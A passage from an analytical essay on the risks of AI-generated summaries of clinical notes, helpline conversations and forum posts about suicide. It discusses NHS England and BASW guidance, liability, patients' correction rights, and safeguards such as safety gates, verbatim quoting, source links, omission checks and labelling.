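Reviewers should consider whether information about another person belongs in the record and remove it if it doesn't, but this instruction needs care with disclosures. In the invented post about the GP and the sertraline, a reviewer could reasonably keep the sister's despair out of the writer's file, but somebody still has to ask whether she is safe. If the summary was the only place where a colleague would have seen her remark, deleting it to protect privacy means the colleague misses the warning.

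NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is for organisations that buy and install the tools. It lists automation bias as a risk and warns that a product may mistake a patient's hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis. Its main remedies are training, monitoring, regular audits and reminders that users must review the text, so it still depends on human review despite the risk of automation bias.

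The audits can have the same weakness. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in 2024 and rated 356 of them for errors and possible harm. This is a practical way to monitor a product, but a doctor who overlooks an omission when signing a note may overlook it again when rating it. Having an auditor check the notes against the recordings would be a better test.

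NHS England also thinks that a tool that summarises with generative AI is probably a medical device, but that one that only transcribes probably isn't. Summarisers would then need to be registered with the medicines and devices regulator. NHS England keeps a list of suppliers that have registered, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete. A listed product's summaries may therefore never have been compared with real conversations about suicide.

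### Guidance for social workers

BASW, the professional association, published its *Generative AI and Social Work Practice Guidance* in March 2025. BASW puts more weight on consent than NHS England does. It reminds social workers that some people won't agree to the use of generative AI on their information, and that people have a right to see what is recorded about them. According to Community Care, BASW also advises against entering sensitive personal details into general chatbots without explicit, informed consent.

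Nobody has fully settled who is to blame when an AI tool contributes to a bad decision. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice*, a research report for the regulator Social Work England, treats responsibility as an open legal and regulatory concern. Even so, Professional Social Work warned that individual social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccuracies in AI-generated records.

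### Who answers for an error

In the NHS, the professional who approves a note is responsible for its accuracy, but the organisation may have to pay if an error leads to a claim. NHS England describes liability for AI products as complex and largely untested in the courts. If no other party is clearly liable, or the supplier lacks enough cover, the hospital trust or GP practice may have to meet the claim, because it can't transfer its duty of care to a supplier. It could then try to recover the money from the supplier, so NHS England recommends clear contracts.

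This arrangement gives an injured patient someone to claim against. It does less to prevent errors, because it makes the professional responsible for the step that experiments show to be unreliable. A clinician who has four minutes for each note can be held accountable for errors that very few people would have caught. The organisation sets that time, so it should also be accountable for that decision.

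### How the person described can correct a record

UK data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data correct, not misleading and up to date. According to NHS England, people can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate data or complete incomplete data. The right to ask for completion is useful because it covers omissions. For example, if a record mentions someone's past suicidal thoughts but leaves out that they now deny having them, they can ask for the denial to be added, even though everything in the record is true.

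Suppose a summary attributes suicidal thoughts to a client who never mentioned any, and the social worker or nurse has approved it. The client can ask for a copy of the record, and the organisation has one month to provide it. Under NHS England's guidance, the copy must include any recording and transcript that still exist, and the organisation must pause deletion once it receives the request. The client can then ask for a correction. While the organisation considers this, the client can ask it to restrict the data, which means staff may not use or delete the disputed statement. If the statement has spread to other records, the organisation must correct those as well.

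The client has to know about the error to begin this process, and many people never read their records. The client may also lack evidence, because NHS England allows staff to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has approved the summary, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects the client's privacy but removes the best proof of what the client said, so a dispute six months later would have to rely on two people's memories and a signed note.

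A compromise would be to keep the recording for a fixed period after the client has had a chance to read the summary. NHS England's exception for monitoring may allow this, but keeping a recording of someone talking about suicide for longer also means that more people could gain access to it.

These guidelines cover health and care services, so they offer little to the writer of a forum post, who may never learn that a moderator or a stranger has read a summary of it.

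### A checkpoint before the record

Yang and Ha make a more detailed proposal for counselling in *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* (JMIR Formative Research, 2026). They would treat every generated summary as a draft until it had gone through a "safety gate" and a clinician had approved, edited or rejected it.

The gate checks whether the source supports the summary and whether any required section is missing. It also checks whether the summary has lost anything about self-harm, violence or addiction, sounds too certain about a diagnosis, or reveals private details. A reviewer who dismisses a warning about suicide must write down a reason. The final record includes the approved summary, the warning, the reviewer's name, the time and the action taken. A manager investigating a missed risk could then see whether the software failed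 to raise a warning or a person overruled it.

Yang and Ha tried simple keyword rules on 139 summaries of Korean counselling sessions. KoAlpaca, which is built on a 12.8-billion-parameter language model, wrote the summaries.

| Rule | Summaries flagged, out of 139 |
|---|---|
| Self-harm or suicide keyword lost | 8 |
| Trauma or violence keyword lost | 21 |
| Clinical or risk keyword without support | 57 |
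| Too much certainty about a diagnosis | 44 |
| Medicalised wording | 76 |
| Any rule, including those on length and missing sections | 127 |

Yang and Ha stress that these figures are not error rates, because no clinician checked whether the flags were right. Summaries of eight of the 139 sessions lost a suicide keyword, but this 6% is not the chance of losing a risk statement. Many of the sessions may not have mentioned suicide, and the rate among those that did would then be higher.

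The rules flagged 91% of the summaries, so they saved a reviewer almost no work. They also can't distinguish a denial from a plan, and neither can the search for clinical terms in Qian and colleagues' system.

Yang and Ha illustrate the gate with an invented client who talks about hopelessness, being unable to continue and burdening the family. The gate stops a summary that mentions only anxiety and poor sleep. A gate should catch this kind of case, but a keyword rule would probably miss it.

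The framework also sets out when an organisation may move from offline research to a supervised pilot and then to wider use. Each step requires evidence from the organisation's own setting, including how many risks the system misses and how much review work it creates. Yang and Ha advise against any use without human confirmation. They haven't tested the framework with clinicians or clients and don't claim that it makes counselling safer. Its most useful contribution for now is the written reason for dismissing a warning, which takes little effort to write and gives an auditor something to examine.

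### Copying risk statements and medication word for word

A summary could copy the sentences about suicide and medicines word for word and paraphrase only the rest. Copying would prevent errors in those sentences such as a swapped drug name or a denial reported as an admission. A simple program could then check that each copied sentence appears in the source, without a model judge.

Choosing what to copy is harder. Extract-then-generate prompting had mixed results, and the models sometimes missed crucial evidence. A copied sentence can also mislead without the sentences around it. A summary of the invented post should never include "Two winters ago I thought about suicide a lot" without "I don't now, honestly", and the sister's remark needs the words that identify her as the speaker. A sensible rule would be to copy the sentences on either side as well, and to copy too much when in doubt.

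Quoting exact wording also creates a privacy problem, because anyone who searches for a sentence quoted from a public forum may find the writer's other posts. This hardly matters within a helpline or a moderation team, where staff can already open the original. If a summary leaves the organisation, a careful paraphrase may be safer for the writer, even though it brings back the risk of error.

### Linking each claim to its source passage

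Links from a summary to its source text make checking quicker, because a reader who doubts "back on sertraline" can go straight to the original sentence. NYU Langone added links to its AI-generated summaries after its study, so that study isn't evidence that they work.

A pilot at Stanford tested a tool whose summaries included citations. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the drafts as safe and errors as rare. According to epocrates, a medical information service, doctors in the pilot never reported a wrong citation and rarely reported invented content (2%). They most often reported missing information (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%). Some of the missing information became available only after the tool wrote its draft overnight.

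Links from a summary to the transcript probably don't help reviewers find omissions, since a missing statement has no link to click. Links may also reassure people who never follow them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving reasons for an AI recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. If staff delete the transcript after approving the summary, the links won't work for later readers.

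Finding omissions requires working from the source to the summary. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in a transcript and then look for each one in the note. They tested this method on notes with a single fact removed and on complete notes. One version flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both did better than ordinary model judges, which could barely tell the two kinds of note apart, but they still missed most of the omissions.

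The checking programs failed almost completely when an omitted fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. Suppose a summary omits that the writer attempted suicide in May but later says they have slept badly "since the attempt". A program may treat the attempt as covered, and a hurried reviewer may make the same mistake.

A short list would suit human reviewers too. A form could ask what the source says about present suicidal thoughts, past attempts, current medicines and other people at risk, and whether the summary matches, instead of asking whether anything is missing. Reviewers would then know what to look for, though Fox and colleagues tested the idea on models, not people.

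### Marking uncertainty

Summaries should keep the writer's own expressions of doubt, such as "might" and "no idea really". People drop these words too, not only models. Fox and colleagues used AI models to audit 98 reference notes by clinicians and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. In one case, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. A reviewer who drops expressions of doubt in their own notes may not notice when a model's summary does the same.

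A summary can also show that nobody raised a subject. The scribe in the Dubai study did this by marking parts of the assessment as "not done". For suicide risk, such an entry is much better than a blank, because readers may take a blank for a denial. A forum summary could similarly include "the post does not mention suicide", provided the model handles indirect statements correctly.

Flagging its own mistakes is harder for a model. The Dubai scribe evidently gave no warning when it wrongly recorded a euphoric mood. Flagging some claims as doubtful may also lead readers to trust the rest more than they should. Flags are most useful where the source is visibly unclear, for example when a pronoun could refer to two people or a post gives no date.

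### Declining to summarise

A tool could withhold its summary of a post that it is likely to get wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a similar idea on 259 clinicians making treatment decisions. Inaccurate AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy recovered, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. This happened only among clinicians who had no experience with AI.

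They may have assumed that nothing was wrong because the system flagged nothing. A moderator who sees summaries for most posts and none for one could make the same assumption about that post, which may be the most urgent in the queue. When the system refuses to summarize a post, it should therefore open the original or move it up the queue, and say plainly that a person needs to read it.

Refusal was also easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong and withheld exactly those. A summariser would have to identify which posts it had misinterpreted, and it would sometimes assign high confidence to an incorrect summary.

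Refusal also burdens staff, because a professional who leaves the scribe off during a sensitive conversation has to write the whole note by hand, often after a difficult hour. That may still be the right choice, but only if the employer allows time for it.

### Labelling

NHS England suggests ending each letter or summary with a line stating that an AI scribe helped to write it and that it "has been reviewed by the health or care professional who takes responsibility". A patient then knows whom to contact about a mistake, which Apple's italics do not indicate.

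Labels probably do little to help readers find errors. William Small, who led the NYU Langone study, told Becker's that users need to know that AI makes errors, what types it makes, and that it can convince clinicians its text is correct. Users can't learn that from a standard sentence at the bottom of every letter. Such a sentence may even do harm if the reviewer only glanced at the draft, because the reader believes a professional has checked it.

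A more specific label would help more. If the label reads "Summarised from a forum post of 3 March; reviewer compared it with the post", a case manager can judge how much to trust the summary and knows where to check it. The label also has to stay with the summary when someone copies it into another record.

### Letting the writer approve the summary

Writers know whose illness it was, whether they restarted the tablets and what they meant by "I'm done". In seconds, they could correct an attribution error that a professional might never notice. A forum that offers to generate a TL;DR can easily show the writer the draft before anyone else sees it.

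Writers are still imperfect reviewers. In their own TL;DRs, they leave out diagnoses and add conclusions that aren't in the post. Someone in distress may approve anything to get the post online, or may soften a statement about suicide because a parent will read it. The platform should therefore apply the writer's review only to the summary and keep any warning based on the original post.

Approval also takes time that an emergency doesn't allow. A counsellor who reads that someone is in immediate danger shouldn't wait for that person, who may be unable to reply, to confirm the wording.

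Before a helpline conversation ends, the counsellor could read the important lines back to the client: "You thought about suicide two winters ago, you don't now, and you're worried about your sister. Have I got that right?" At that point the client is still there to answer, the counsellor remembers what they said, and the transcript still exists.
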